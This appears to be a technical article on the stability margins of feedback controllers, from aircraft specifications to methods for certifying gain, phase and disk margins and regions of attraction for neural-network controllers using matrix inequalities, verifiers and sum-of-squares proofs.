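The traditional American military requirement is a gain margin of 6 decibels (dB) and a phase margin of 45 degrees. Six decibels is a factor of two, so the loop must stay stable if the gain doubles or halves. The 1975 specification applied these margins at normal operating speeds to motions between 0.06 cycles per second and the frequency at which the airframe starts to bend. Slower motions needed only 4.5 dB and 30 degrees, while bending at higher frequencies needed 8 dB and 60 degrees. The margins had to hold for the worst centre of gravity, mass distribution and external load. They were based more on experience than on theory, since they were in the range that earlier successful aircraft had used.

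The required margins are stricter at high frequency because models are less accurate there. Seiler and colleagues compare measurements from many hard disk drives with the simple model that engineers used to design the controller. The measurements agree with the model up to 2 or 3 radians per second on a rescaled frequency axis, but beyond that both gain and phase scatter. A rule-of-thumb phase margin such as 45 degrees may therefore be enough for a slow controller but too small for a fast one on the same drive.

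The Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) replaced the 1975 specification, but only for existing designs. New designs follow an industry standard, SAE AS94900, which also calls for a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

Civil rules set fewer numerical limits. For airliners, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires flight tests to demonstrate a "proper margin of damping" against flutter and similar instabilities. Its accompanying guidance, *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), specifies "adequate" gain and phase margins for structural vibrations in any single feedback loop, but gives no number. The guidance isn't legally binding, and a manufacturer can propose another method.

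For rockets, NASA's *Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reduction Considerations* (2022) gives current best practice as a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 30 degrees for the vehicle's rigid-body motion, using the best estimates of its parameters. When engineers vary those parameters over their expected ranges, at least 3 dB and 20 degrees should remain.

### The disk margin

Real modelling errors usually change gain and phase together, which the separate margins don't cover. In the example above, the loop stays stable until the gain alone rises by 260 percent or the phase alone lags by 29 degrees. But a 23 percent rise in gain together with a 23 degree lag brings it to the edge of instability.

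Seiler and colleagues also give a more extreme loop. It has a phase margin of 45 degrees and tolerates gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1, so it satisfies the traditional requirement. Yet its coefficients imply that raising the gain by 10 percent and adding 5 degrees of lag, at about 2.3 radians per second, is enough to destabilise it. They point out that controllers designed by hand had too few adjustable parameters to produce such a loop. Automated optimisation over a rich class of controllers can improve both margins while making the loop more fragile to combined changes. Training a network is optimisation over a very rich class, so gain and phase margins are less trustworthy for networks than for older controllers.

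The disk margin covers combined changes. In its symmetric form, the modelling error can be any factor

$$f=\frac{2+\delta}{2-\delta},\qquad |\delta|<\alpha$$

where $\delta$ is a complex number. These factors fill a disk around 1 that grows with $\alpha$, and the disk margin is the largest $\alpha$ for which the loop stays stable for all of them. For a stable linear loop with one signal path, the formula of Seiler and colleagues amounts to

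$$\alpha_{\max}=\min_{\omega}\ \frac{2\,|1+L(j\omega)|}{|1-L(j\omega)|}$$

The numerator contains the distance between $L$ and −1, so a loop that passes close to −1 from any direction has a small disk margin.

Setting $\delta=\pm\alpha$ gives the guaranteed gain range, and the guaranteed phase margin is $2\arctan(\alpha/2)$. For $\alpha=0.353$,

$$\frac{2-0.353}{2+0.353}=0.70,\qquad \frac{2+0.353}{2-0.353}=1.43,\qquad 2\arctan(0.1765)=20^\circ$$

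A factor of 1.43 is about 3 dB. The guarantee also covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase, so if the gain rises by 20 percent, the phase can still lag by 17 degrees.

| $\alpha$ | Gain range | In decibels | Phase | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.88 to 1.14 | 1.1 | 7° | The extreme loop |
| 0.353 | 0.70 to 1.43 | 3.1 | 20° | Close to NASA's minimum with varied parameters |
| 0.46 | 0.63 to 1.59 | 4.0 | 26° | The loop with gain margin 3.6 |
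| 0.67 | 0.50 to 2.00 | 6.0 | 37° | Enough for 6 dB |
| 0.83 | 0.41 to 2.41 | 7.7 | 45° | Enough for 6 dB and 45° |

Most aircraft have several loops. Under the 1975 specification, engineers varied one loop at a time and held the others at nominal values. Seiler and colleagues warn that this method can be too optimistic, because small errors in several channels can add up. A version of the disk margin lets all channels vary at once, which suits a network that turns many measurements into several commands.

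Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, required a small network controlling a simulated cart that carries a flexible rod to have $\alpha=0.353$. The formula above requires $L(j\omega)$, which a network doesn't have, so they needed different mathematics to guarantee that value.

### A loop with one neuron

The simplest possible network controller is a single tanh neuron that issues the command $g\tanh(2x)$, with $g=1$ for now. Its gain is 2 for small waves around zero, but 0.14 for small waves around $x=1$, where the tanh curve is almost flat. A sine wave of amplitude 1 centred on zero comes out with flattened peaks and a gain of about 1.1 at its original frequency. The output also contains new waves at three times, five times and higher odd multiples of that frequency. Because the gain depends on the operating point and the signal's size,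 no single frequency response describes the neuron.

Now let it control a plant that drifts away from zero by itself:

$$\dot x = x-g\tanh(2x)$$

Here $x$ could be the deviation of an aircraft's nose from the desired angle, in suitable units, and time is in seconds. Near zero, $\tanh(2x)$ is almost exactly $2x$, so $\dot x\approx(1-2g)x$. The linearised loop is stable for every $g$ above 0.5.

At $g=1$, the textbook calculation gives excellent margins. The gain can halve or rise without limit, the phase margin is 60 degrees, and the delay margin is 0.60 seconds. The disk margin is 0.67, nearly twice the value in the cart example.

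But the command can never exceed $g$, while the plant's drift keeps growing with $x$. The state moves away from zero wherever $x>g\tanh(2x)$. For $g=1$ this means beyond about 0.958, so an aircraft that a gust pushes to 0.97 does not return to zero.

A gain error within the permitted margin shrinks the region from which the loop recovers. If $g$ falls from 1 to 0.6, a loss of 4.4 dB, the loop is still within its 6 dB margin but diverges from any start beyond about 0.395. A deviation of 0.5, which the controller would have corrected at the original gain, then grows without limit. The margin describes only behavior near zero, so finding the whole region of recovery takes a separate analysis.

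A conventional linear controller with an actuator limit has the same problem, but its designers know exactly where the limit is. A trained network's response can flatten or steepen anywhere in its input space.

### Linearising at many operating points

Engineers can still compute a network's local gains exactly by differentiating its outputs with respect to its inputs. They can do this at many steady flight conditions and calculate ordinary margins at each one. These calculations take little computing time, and a bad result at a steady condition is a valid warning about small motions around it.

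The practice resembles gain scheduling, in which engineers choose controller gains for a finite number of flight conditions and the computer interpolates between them. Jacklin and colleagues note that interpolation may work poorly in highly nonlinear situations or unanticipated conditions. In a conventional schedule the engineer chooses the interpolation rule, but a network's output between two grid points depends on its training and follows no such rule.

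Adding grid points away from equilibrium doesn't simply fill the gaps, because linearising there shows whether neighbouring trajectories are spreading apart at that moment, not whether the state is moving away from equilibrium. In the tanh loop with $g=1$, the command's slope at $x=0.7$ is only 0.43, too low to hold the plant, so the linearised loop looks unstable even though the state is moving back towards zero at 0.19 per second. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a loop that is stable at every fixed flight condition can become unstable while the conditions change quickly.

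ReLU networks raise a further difficulty if a neuron switches exactly at the equilibrium. Suppose two neurons produce the command

$$u=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

for the same drifting plant, $\dot x=x-u$. For positive $x$ the gain is 3 and the state returns to zero. For negative $x$ the gain is 0.5 and the state runs away. At zero the slope doesn't exist, but differentiation software returns a number anyway. If it takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, as is common, the total gain comes out as 0. If it uses 1, the gain is 3.5 and the loop looks very stable. The controller has neither gain on either side.

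A kink at the equilibrium can result from a deliberate design choice. Junnarkar and colleagues leave the biases out of their network so that it can't shift the equilibrium. Their experiments used tanh, which is smooth, but in a ReLU network without biases every neuron switches at zero input, so all the kinks meet at the point where the engineer wants to linearise. With two inputs and 16 neurons in the first layer, up to 32 linear pieces meet there. Checking each piece separately would catch the problem in the two-neuron example, but it isn't enough in general, because in systems with three or more states two pieces can each be stable alone and still form an unstable loop when joined.

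### Describing functions

A describing function replaces the single gain with one for each input amplitude. The engineer feeds in a sine wave of amplitude $A$ and keeps only the part of the output at the same frequency. For the neuron $\tanh(2x)$, this gain is 2 for tiny waves, 1.1 at amplitude 1 and 0.25 at amplitude 5. The engineer can calculate a margin for each amplitude and see how quickly it shrinks, which linearisation at zero can't show.

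The answer is approximate because the real output isn't a sine wave. The drifting plant needs a gain of at least 1 to hold it, and the describing function falls to 1 at an amplitude of about 1.16. Treating 1.16 as the largest safe deviation would be dangerous, because the true limit is 0.958. The method works best when the loop fails by oscillating and the plant smooths out the higher frequencies, but this loop fails by drifting off in one direction.

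In other cases the describing function shows that a problem found by linearisation is minor. Adding $0.01\sin(10{,}000x)$ to the linear command $2x$, the earlier example of a tiny output error with a steep slope, reduces the linearised delay margin from 0.60 seconds to 15 milliseconds. But for waves much larger than the ripple, the gain is still about 2. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the actual loop would only jitter by roughly 0.01. The 1975 specification allowed for such cases by counting a loop as unstable only if the oscillation exceeded a permitted residual size.

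That specification also required engineers to account for major nonlinearities, and the accompanying advice included simulating the frequency response at several amplitudes of control surface movement. This works well for one known nonlinearity, such as a limit on an actuator's speed. For a network with eight inputs, the gain from one input depends on the amplitudes and relative timing of the waves in the other seven, so tabulating the gains is impractical.

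### Injecting gain and delay in simulation

The most direct test leaves the network as it is. Engineers scale or delay the command between the network and the simulated actuator, increasing the change until the loop fails. The test includes saturation, kinks and everything else in the simulation, and it can run the flight software.

Its weakness is that the result depends on where each run starts. For the tanh loop with $g=1$, the measured gain margins would be:

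| Starting point | Smallest factor that still recovers | Gain margin |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 6.0 dB |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 5.9 dB |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 3.7 dB |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.4 dB |

A reported margin of 5.9 dB therefore means little without the starting points used to measure it. The delay the system can tolerate also depends on the starting point. The linear delay margin was 0.60 seconds, but if a run starts at 0.9 and the first command arrives just 0.11 seconds late, the state drifts past 1, where even the largest command can't bring it back.

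The result also depends on where the engineers insert the block. In a linear loop with one signal path, scaling the sensor signal has the same effect as scaling the command. In the tanh loop, a run that starts at 0.5 survives if the command is scaled down to 0.66, but the sensor signal can be scaled down further, to 0.55, because shrinking the input to a saturated neuron barely changes its output. A thorough test therefore has to vary the scaling of both signals.

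Slow failures are easy to miss. With the command scaled by 0.65, the run from 0.5 eventually diverges, but after two seconds the state has only reached 0.52 and the plot looks almost flat. Longer runs help, as does starting near the worst states found so far. But a search over starting points, manoeuvres and combinations of errors still cannot prove that the system is stable.

In NASA's practice for rockets, engineers calculate the margins from a series of linear models along the flight path and check that they agree with detailed nonlinear simulations of the same flight. NASA advises that further analysis may be necessary where part of the vehicle is significantly nonlinear, and its main example is propellant sloshing in a tank without baffles. By that standard, most network controllers would also need further analysis, because their control law is itself nonlinear.

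## Certifying a stability margin for a network controller

A simulation with added gain or delay tests one starting point and one modelling error at a time. A certificate has to cover all of them, and probably no fast method can do this exactly for every network. Detailleur and Wahby (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, note that deciding whether a loop is stable is in general NP-hard even when its network has a single neuron. Researchers therefore replace each activation function with a simple bound and prove that the loop is stable for every function within the bound, including the real one.

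### Separating out the activation functions

Everything in a network except its activation functions is linear. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, therefore collect the inputs of all the activation functions in one vector $v$ and their outputs in another, $w$. With a linear plant, the whole loop becomes

$$\dot x=Ax+Bw,\qquad v=Cx+Dw,\qquad w_i=\varphi(v_i)$$

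where $x$ contains the plant's state and any internal state of the controller, and $\varphi$ is the activation function. In the tanh loop of the previous section, $\dot x=x-g\tanh(2x)$, the matrices are single numbers: $A=1$, $B=-g$, $C=2$ and $D=0$.

In a network with several layers, $D$ holds the weights that connect each layer to the next. The equation for $w$ always has exactly one solution in an ordinary feed-forward network, but it may have none or several in some recent controllers, where neurons also feed back to each other within a single evaluation. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, prove that there is exactly one solution if, for every neuron, the absolute values of its weights on the neurons' outputs add up to less than 1.

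### Sector bounds

The graphs of tanh and ReLU both lie between the horizontal axis and the line $w=v$. Engineers call this region the sector from 0 to 1, and one quadratic constraint describes it:

$$w\,(v-w)\ \ge\ 0$$

No method can prove the tanh loop stable from this bound alone, because $w=0$ satisfies it. A neuron that always returned zero would leave the plant without control, and the state would grow without limit.

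The bound becomes useful if we restrict the state. For $|x|\le0.5$ the neuron's input $2x$ stays between −1 and 1, and there the tanh curve lies between the line $w=v$ and a line through the origin with slope $\tanh(1)/1\approx0.76$. The local sector is therefore 0.76 to 1, or

$$(w-0.76\,v)(v-w)\ \ge\ 0$$

For positive $x$ the command is then at least $0.76\times2gx$, about $1.52\,gx$. This exceeds the drift $x$ for any gain $g$ above about 0.66, and the same holds with signs reversed for negative $x$. For these gains the Lyapunov function $x^2$ decreases as the state moves towards zero from anywhere in the interval. The state therefore never leaves the interval, which shows that the local sector stays valid instead of assuming it.

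For a network with several layers, Yin and colleagues choose limits for the inputs of the first layer and pass them through the remaining layers by interval arithmetic, which gives each neuron its own local sector. They then look for an ellipsoid of states that the loop can't leave and that keeps the first layer within the chosen limits. Wider limits allow a larger ellipsoid but loosen the sectors, which makes the proof harder and may cause it to fail.

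### The modelling error as a block of bounded gain

To certify a margin, the calculation also has to include errors in the plant model. Let $\tilde u$ be the command that the controller computes and $u$ the command that the plant effectively receives. Junnarkar and colleagues connect the two through an unknown block $\Delta$:

$$u=\tilde u+w_p,\qquad v_p=\tilde u+\tfrac12w_p,\qquad w_p=\Delta(v_p)$$

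If $\Delta$ simply multiplies its input by a number $\delta$, then $u=\frac{2+\delta}{2-\delta}\,\tilde u$, which is the factor that defines the disk margin. But $\Delta$ can also be nonlinear or change over time, as long as

$$\int_0^T\big(\alpha^2v_p^2-w_p^2\big)\,dt\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every }T\ge0$$

An integral quadratic constraint limits the running total of a quadratic function of a block's inputs and outputs, whereas a sector bound must hold at every moment. The constraint therefore allows the block to store energy and release it later, as a slow actuator does.

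### The matrix inequality

The last ingredient is a quadratic Lyapunov function $V=x^{\mathsf T}Xx$ with an unknown positive definite matrix $X$. For a single command, the test asks whether some $X$ and some non-negative weights $\lambda$ satisfy

$$\frac{dV}{dt}+\lambda_p\big(\alpha^2v_p^2-w_p^2\big)+\sum_i2\lambda_iw_i(v_i-w_i)\ \le\ 0$$

for all values of $x$, $w$ and $w_p$, whether or not a real activation function could produce them. If so, $V$ can never rise above its starting value, because the activation terms are never negative and neither is the running total of the uncertainty term. A slightly stricter inequality makes the state return to equilibrium.

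The left side is a quadratic expression that is never positive exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no positive eigenvalue. That matrix depends linearly on $X$ and the weights, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Standard semidefinite programming solvers can find suitable values or show that none exist. Since $\alpha^2$ multiplies an unknown weight, engineers fix $\alpha$ before each run and find the largest certifiable value by bisection. If the test succeeds at 0.4 and fails at 0.8, they try 0.6 next.

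The tanh loop is simple enough to solve by hand. With $g=1$ and $|x|\le r$, the controller's gain from state to command is at least $k=\tanh(2r)/r$, and the largest certified value is

$$\alpha=\frac{2(k-1)}{k+1}$$

| Starting points covered | Lowest gain $k$ | Certified $\alpha$ | Gain factor can fall to | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 37° |
| Within 0.3 | 1.79 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 32° |
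| Within 0.5 | 1.52 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 23° |
| Within 0.7 | 1.26 | 0.23 | 0.79 | 13° |
| Within 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3° |

The gain factors for 0.5 and 0.9 equal the ones a simulation would find, so the test is not conservative in this example. The margin depends heavily on the region, and $\alpha=0.353$ applies only to starting points within about 0.57 of zero. Calafiore and El Ghaoui make the general point that an unstable plant with a hard actuator limit can have only regional certificates, whatever its controller.

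A certified disk margin doesn't directly give a delay margin. The usual formula needs the frequency at which the loop's gain is 1, and a loop with a network controller has no such frequency. A delay also adds more phase lag at higher frequencies, so even a very short delay falls outside the disk at some frequency. The second theorem of Yin and colleagues uses separate integral constraints to cover delays.

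### The 2024 experiment

Junnarkar and colleagues used the matrix inequality both during training and to check the result. Their simulated plant is a 1 kg cart carrying a 1-metre flexible rod with a 0.1 kg mass on top. The controller measures the position of the tip and pushes the cart. It has two internal states, 16 tanh neurons and a parallel linear path.

Each round of training begins with a reinforcement learning step that adjusts the controller to increase its reward. A solver then checks whether the new controller has a disk margin of at least 0.353. If it does, training continues. Otherwise a projection step looks for a nearby controller that passes. Searching for the weights and $X$ together is difficult because the inequality contains products of the two. The researchers therefore change variables so that only $\lambda_p$ has to stay fixed, solve for a new $X$ and $\lambda_i$, and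 then find the closest controller that passes with those values.

The certification uses the global sector from 0 to 1, which had failed for the tanh loop. It works here because the controller includes a linear path. The sector allows every neuron to return zero, so the linear part must pass the test by itself. The certified controller is in effect a robust linear controller with a nonlinear correction small enough to preserve the margin.

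The reward at each time step is $e^{-\|x\|^2}+e^{-u^2}$, so it is highest when deviations and forces are small. A run lasts two seconds, or 2,000 steps, so the maximum total reward is 4,000. The researchers trained each type of controller three times. Two kinds of network without a guarantee averaged about 3,000, the certified network about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same guarantee about 1,500.

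The certified network's reward was therefore halfway between those of the linear controller and the unconstrained networks. But the reward is a poor measure of control quality. Applying no force earns 1 per step from the second term, for a total of at least 2,000, more than the linear controller earned. A controller that applied no force would fail the stability test, because nothing would stop a rolling cart. Some of the unconstrained networks' advantage may come from applying less force rather than from positioning the rod better.

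Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that, for the plant $x_{k+1}=1.5x_k+u_k$ with commands limited to ±1, a network of two ReLU neurons has a lower expected cost than any linear controller whose commands stay within that limit. The network computes $-1.5x$ and clips the result to ±1, and a linear controller with gain 1.5 would do the same if the actuator clipped its commands. The proof shows that saturating the command can be useful, so it is a weaker argument for using a trained network than it first appears.

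A larger problem with the cart experiment is that the certificate and the simulation use different models. The certificate applies to a rigid rod, described by position and velocity alone, while the simulation also includes bending. Engineers normally design on a simple model and rely on the margin to cover what the model leaves out, but this margin doesn't cover the bending. According to the published equations, a very fast oscillating force moves the flexible rod's tip in the opposite direction from the rigid rod's tip, with about an eighth of the amplitude. That corresponds to a factor of −0.13, while the disk for $\alpha=0.353$ contains only factors near 1. The simulation also limits the force to 20 newtons, which the certified model does not.

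The controller may still work on the flexible rod, since errors at frequencies where the loop's gain is small often do no harm. But the evidence for the rod comes from simulation, and the proof covers a different plant. Integral constraints with filters could help, because they can allow large errors at high frequencies and only small ones at low frequencies. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) uses such filters to describe the plant uncertainty, whereas the margin paper uses constraints without filters to keep the computation manageable.

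The required margin was also modest. Guaranteeing the traditional aircraft margins of 6 dB and 45 degrees would take an $\alpha$ of about 0.83, more than twice the value used. The researchers note that choosing $\alpha$ involves a tradeoff between reward and robustness, but they report no results for a stricter value, so we don't know how much of the network's advantage would remain.

### When the test fails

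If the solver finds no suitable $X$, the loop may still be stable. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) explain in *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* that a certificate based on quadratic constraints must hold for a large set of networks at once, so the test fails if it does not hold for even one of them. The test also requires a quadratic Lyapunov function, and some stable loops have only more complicated ones.

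Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, measured how conservative the quadratic constraints can be. They simulated a pendulum that a motor holds upright, with a torque limit barely above what holding it horizontal requires. The controller has two internal states and eight ReLU neurons. The certificate must show that the loop stays stable even if the torque is wrong by up to 25 percent at any moment. The LMI method describes the neurons, the torque limit and the pendulum's sine term with quadratic constraints, while the verifier α,β-CROWN works with the actual functions.

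| Method | Certified area (rad · rad/s) | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.80 | 2 seconds |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and Lyapunov function | 6.0 | 21 minutes |
| The same, with a trained Lyapunov function | 7.1 | 106 minutes |
| The same, with a trained controller as well | 8.1 | 115 minutes |

The area is the size of the region of angles and angular velocities from which the certificate guarantees stability. The first two rows use the same loop and Lyapunov function, so the more than sevenfold difference in area comes from how the two methods describe the nonlinear parts. An engineer with only the LMI result would greatly underestimate the controller's stability region.

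The better result covers a gain error of 25 percent, or roughly 2 dB, well below the usual 6 dB. Because the constraint applies at each moment separately, it covers changes in gain but not the lags that a phase margin allows for. Integral constraints are left to future work, so the method doesn't yet certify a disk margin. It also excludes a small ball around the equilibrium, where the verifier can't prove a strict inequality, and applies to a discrete-time version of the loop with steps of 0.01 seconds.

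### The cost of more neurons

The LMI for the cart is small. With four states, 16 neurons and one uncertain command, the matrix has 21 rows and columns, and the solver has 27 unknowns: ten in $X$, one weight for each neuron and one for the uncertainty. The projection takes more computation because the controller's own parameters are also unknowns, and training may repeat it after every learning step.

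Each additional neuron adds a row, a column and at least one unknown. With a general-purpose solver, ten times as many neurons can require about ten thousand times as much computation. A controller with a few dozen neurons is therefore easy to check, but a camera network with hundreds of thousands is far too large for this method. The method also needs a model of everything in the loop, which for a camera network would include how the image changes as the vehicle moves.

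Montazeri Hedesh and Siami (2024), in *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity*, compute one sector for the whole network by multiplying the absolute values of the weights from layer to layer, which is fast even for large networks. Their theorem applies only to positive systems, whose states, such as chemical concentrations, never become negative. The sector is symmetric around zero, so it includes a network that always outputs zero. The test can therefore show that a network preserves the stability of a plant that is already stable without control, but not that it stabilises an unstable one.

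### Tighter descriptions of the neurons

A sector bound treats each moment separately. It would allow a neuron to answer the input 1 with 0.2 now and with 0.9 a moment later, although a real activation function always gives the same answer. Tanh and ReLU also never decrease, and their slope never exceeds 1. For any two inputs $v_1$ and $v_2$ of the same neuron, at the same time or at different times, this means

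$$(w_1-w_2)\big((v_1-v_2)-(w_1-w_2)\big)\ \ge\ 0$$

Zames–Falb multipliers are integral constraints that combine such relations across time. Yin and colleagues use the simplest kind, "off-by-one", which compares each time step with the one before it. In 2021, Pauli and colleagues applied to networks an acausal version, which uses later values as well as earlier ones. These constraints exclude many false alarms, but the filters they require add states to the LMI. They can't extend the region in which the tanh loop is stable, because the loop diverges beyond 0.958.

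ReLU neurons need different constraints. A local sector doesn't help if a neuron's input can change sign, because the neuron's output is zero on one side however small the region. Consider the controller

$$u=2y_1-2y_2,\qquad y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\quad y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

This network computes $u=2x$, which stabilises the plant $\dot x=x-u$, which is unstable without control. But the sector bounds allow both neurons to output zero, so the ordinary test fails to certify stability.

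A ReLU satisfies stronger relations than its sector. Its output is either zero or equal to its input, so $y_1(y_1-x)=0$ and $y_2(y_2+x)=0$. The output is also never less than the input, so $y_1-x$ and $y_2+x$ are never negative, and neither is their product. Together these relations give

$$(u-2x)(4x-u)=8\,(y_1-x)(y_2+x)\ \ge\ 0$$

The command therefore lies between $2x$ and $4x$, which is enough to prove stability. The crucial product involves a pair of neurons, and the number of pairs grows from 120 for 16 neurons to about half a million for 1,000.

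Detailleur and colleagues go further by describing the network with polynomial equations and inequalities, which can represent it exactly. They search for a stability certificate with sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. They say the method may scale to hundreds of neurons. They used it to certify local stability for a model of a small two-wheeled balancing robot, and the network also balanced the real robot.

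### Controllers that are stable by construction

The Youla parameterisation, an older idea from linear control, lets training produce only stable controllers, so engineers don't need to project after each training step. The engineer starts with a stable plant or stabilises one with a simple base controller. The software runs a model of that system alongside the real one and subtracts the predicted measurement from the actual one. The network receives only this difference, and the software adds the network's output to the command.

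If the model is exact, the subtraction cancels the effect of the command and leaves only disturbances and the fading effect of the starting state, so the network's output never feeds back into its input. A network that is stable on its own can't destabilise such a loop. Some types of recurrent network are stable for all parameter values, so engineers can train them by ordinary gradient descent without solving an LMI at each step. In their survey of these methods, Junnarkar and colleagues report that some work only with linear plants and that one extension to nonlinear plants assumes a stabilising base controller.

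A model never matches the real plant exactly, so part of the command's effect remains in the difference between their outputs. The network acts on that difference, which creates a feedback loop again. The loop stays stable if the gain of the model error multiplied by the gain of the network is less than 1. For example, if the network can amplify the difference by up to 5, the gain of the model error must stay below 0.2. Stability by construction therefore applies only to the nominal plant, and a margin still requires a limit on the network's gain. For unstable plants with limited actuators, the guarantee also covers at best a limited region of states.

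Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2026), in *LMI-Net*, instead build the projection into the network as a layer whose output satisfies a given LMI. In tests that included designing controllers for a family of disturbed linear systems, this satisfied the constraints much more often than penalising violations during training. The layer approaches a valid result iteratively, so its output still needs a final check if the program stops early. Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, design a controller for systems that already have a network in the loop, and it guarantees stability near a chosen equilibrium.

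During training, Calafiore and El Ghaoui require only that the network's equations have a unique solution. They then solve the LMI for the finished controller. If the controller fails this test, they retrain it with a penalty for the size of the violation. The guarantee comes from the final test alone, so it doesn't depend on the training method. The test is also easy to repeat independently. For the cart, a checker needs only the plant model, the controller's weights and the solver's 27 numbers to confirm the signs of the eigenvalues of two small matrices. It should require a little slack, because semidefinite solvers satisfy their constraints only to within a tolerance.

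## Proving stability within a region

A stability certificate is more useful when it covers a larger set of starting states, because a gust can leave an aircraft far from its equilibrium. The region of attraction is the full set of starting states from which a control loop returns to its equilibrium. Engineers usually can't compute this region exactly, so they look for a large set that provably lies inside it.

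### Lyapunov conditions in discrete time

Control software issues commands at fixed intervals, so it is natural to describe the loop as $x_{k+1}=g(x_k)$, where $g$ combines the plant and the network. With the equilibrium at zero, a Lyapunov function $V$ has to satisfy

$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0,\qquad V(g(x))<V(x)\qquad\text{for all }x\neq0$$

The tanh loop with a time step of 0.1 is

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+0.1\,\big(x_k-\tanh(2x_k)\big)$$

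With $V=x^2$, a state at 0.5 moves to 0.474, and $V$ falls from 0.25 to 0.225. A state at 1.0 moves to 1.004, and $V$ rises from 1 to 1.007. The conditions hold up to about 0.958, where the loop starts to diverge.

Suppose the Lyapunov conditions hold on a bounded sublevel set, the states with $V(x)\le\rho$. A state that starts inside can't leave, because $V$ would have to rise above $\rho$. Since $V$ falls at every step and can't go below zero, it approaches a limit. If that limit were positive, the state would stay some fixed distance from the equilibrium. $V$ would then fall by at least a fixed amount per step (assuming $g$ and $V$ are continuous) and eventually become negative, which is impossible. The limit is therefore zero, and the state converges to the equilibrium.

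A step can lower $V$ and still leave the box in which $V$ was shown to fall. Suppose the box holds two states between −1 and 1, and $V=x_1^2+10x_2^2$. A step from (0.9, 0.9) to (1.5, 0.3) lowers $V$ from 8.9 to 3.15 but ends outside the box. The largest sublevel set that fits in the box has $\rho=1$, an ellipse with about a quarter of the box's area. A poorly shaped Lyapunov function therefore leaves most of the states that a verifier has checked outside the region proved stable.

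Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes as input sets. In their tutorial on the tool, Li and colleagues therefore rewrite the condition so that every state in the box must satisfy either $V(x)>\rho$ or the decrease condition. For the tanh loop, the original condition fails on the box from −1 to 1 because states such as 1.0 violate it, but the rewritten one holds with $\rho=0.9$. In discrete time, the verifier must also show that the next state stays in the box. Otherwise the state could jump to a separate piece of the sublevel set outside the box, where the decrease condition hasn't been checked.

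### Close to the equilibrium

The decrease in $V$ shrinks to zero as $x$ approaches zero. In the tanh loop it is about 0.0255 at $x=0.5$, 0.0019 at 0.1 and 0.00002 at 0.01. A verifier therefore cannot prove a strict decrease on any box containing zero, and it needs very small boxes nearby. With plain interval bounds, the outer end of each box can be at most 9 percent further from zero than the inner end. The verifier then needs about 27 boxes on each side to get ten times closer to zero, and no finite number of boxes reaches it.

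One remedy is a small tolerance. The example code of Li and colleagues checks

$$V(g(x))-V(x)+0.1\,V(x)<10^{-6}$$

This implies that $V$ eventually falls to $10^{-5}$ or less, so with $V=x^2$ the state ends up within about 0.003 of zero. It doesn't prove that the state converges to zero. Without the term $0.1\,V(x)$, $V$ could rise by almost a millionth at every step and the state could slowly drift out of the region. But requiring $V$ to fall by 10 percent per step nearly halves the certified region in the tanh loop, because $V$ falls that fast only up to about 0.507.

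The other remedy is to prove stability separately in a small neighbourhood of zero. For $|x|\le0.1$, the ratio $\tanh(2x)/x$ is at least 1.97, so each step multiplies the state by at most 0.903. This inequality covers the whole neighbourhood, including zero. For systems with several state variables, engineers linearise the loop, find a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear part, and show that within some ellipsoid the remaining terms are too small to stop the function from decreasing. The verifier then only has to check states outside that ellipsoid.

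### Hard even with one neuron

Deciding stability is in general NP-hard even with a single neuron, a result that Detailleur and Wahby cite. A query about one evaluation of a one-neuron ReLU network takes at most two linear programs, but stability concerns an unlimited number of evaluations. If the plant is linear, the loop follows one linear law when the neuron is on and another when it is off, so over 50 steps there are up to $2^{50}$ sequences of on and off, about $10^{15}$. The hard cases have many state variables. With only one, as in the tanh loop, a plot of the next state against the present one is enough to decide stability.

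A Lyapunov function $V$ removes the need to follow these sequences because its conditions concern only one step. But as with the matrix inequalities for margins, a failed proof doesn't show that the loop is unstable. Methods differ mainly in how they find $V$ and how they prove the inequality.

### Sum-of-squares programming

Sum-of-squares programming searches for $V$ and its proof together. Take a loop without a network, $x_{k+1}=\tfrac12x_k+\tfrac12x_k^3$, again with $V=x^2$. The decrease in one step is

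$$x^2-\big(\tfrac12x+\tfrac12x^3\big)^2=(1-x^2)\big(\tfrac34x^2+\tfrac14x^4\big)$$

The last factor is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and $V$ falls for every $x$ between −1 and 1 except zero. Anyone can check this by multiplying out the right-hand side. The proof also holds arbitrarily close to zero without a tolerance, because the factor $x^2$ shrinks along with the decrease in $V$.

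To include a network, Detailleur and Wahby describe each neuron by polynomial equations and inequalities, which are exact for a ReLU. No polynomial equation describes tanh, so the method bounds it, for instance between −1 and 1 and within the sector from 0 to 1. These bounds are too loose to prove the tanh loop stable. Detailleur and Wahby propose new activation functions that resemble tanh but have an exact polynomial description, which helps engineers who can choose the activation function before training. The method also requires the plant's equations to be polynomial.

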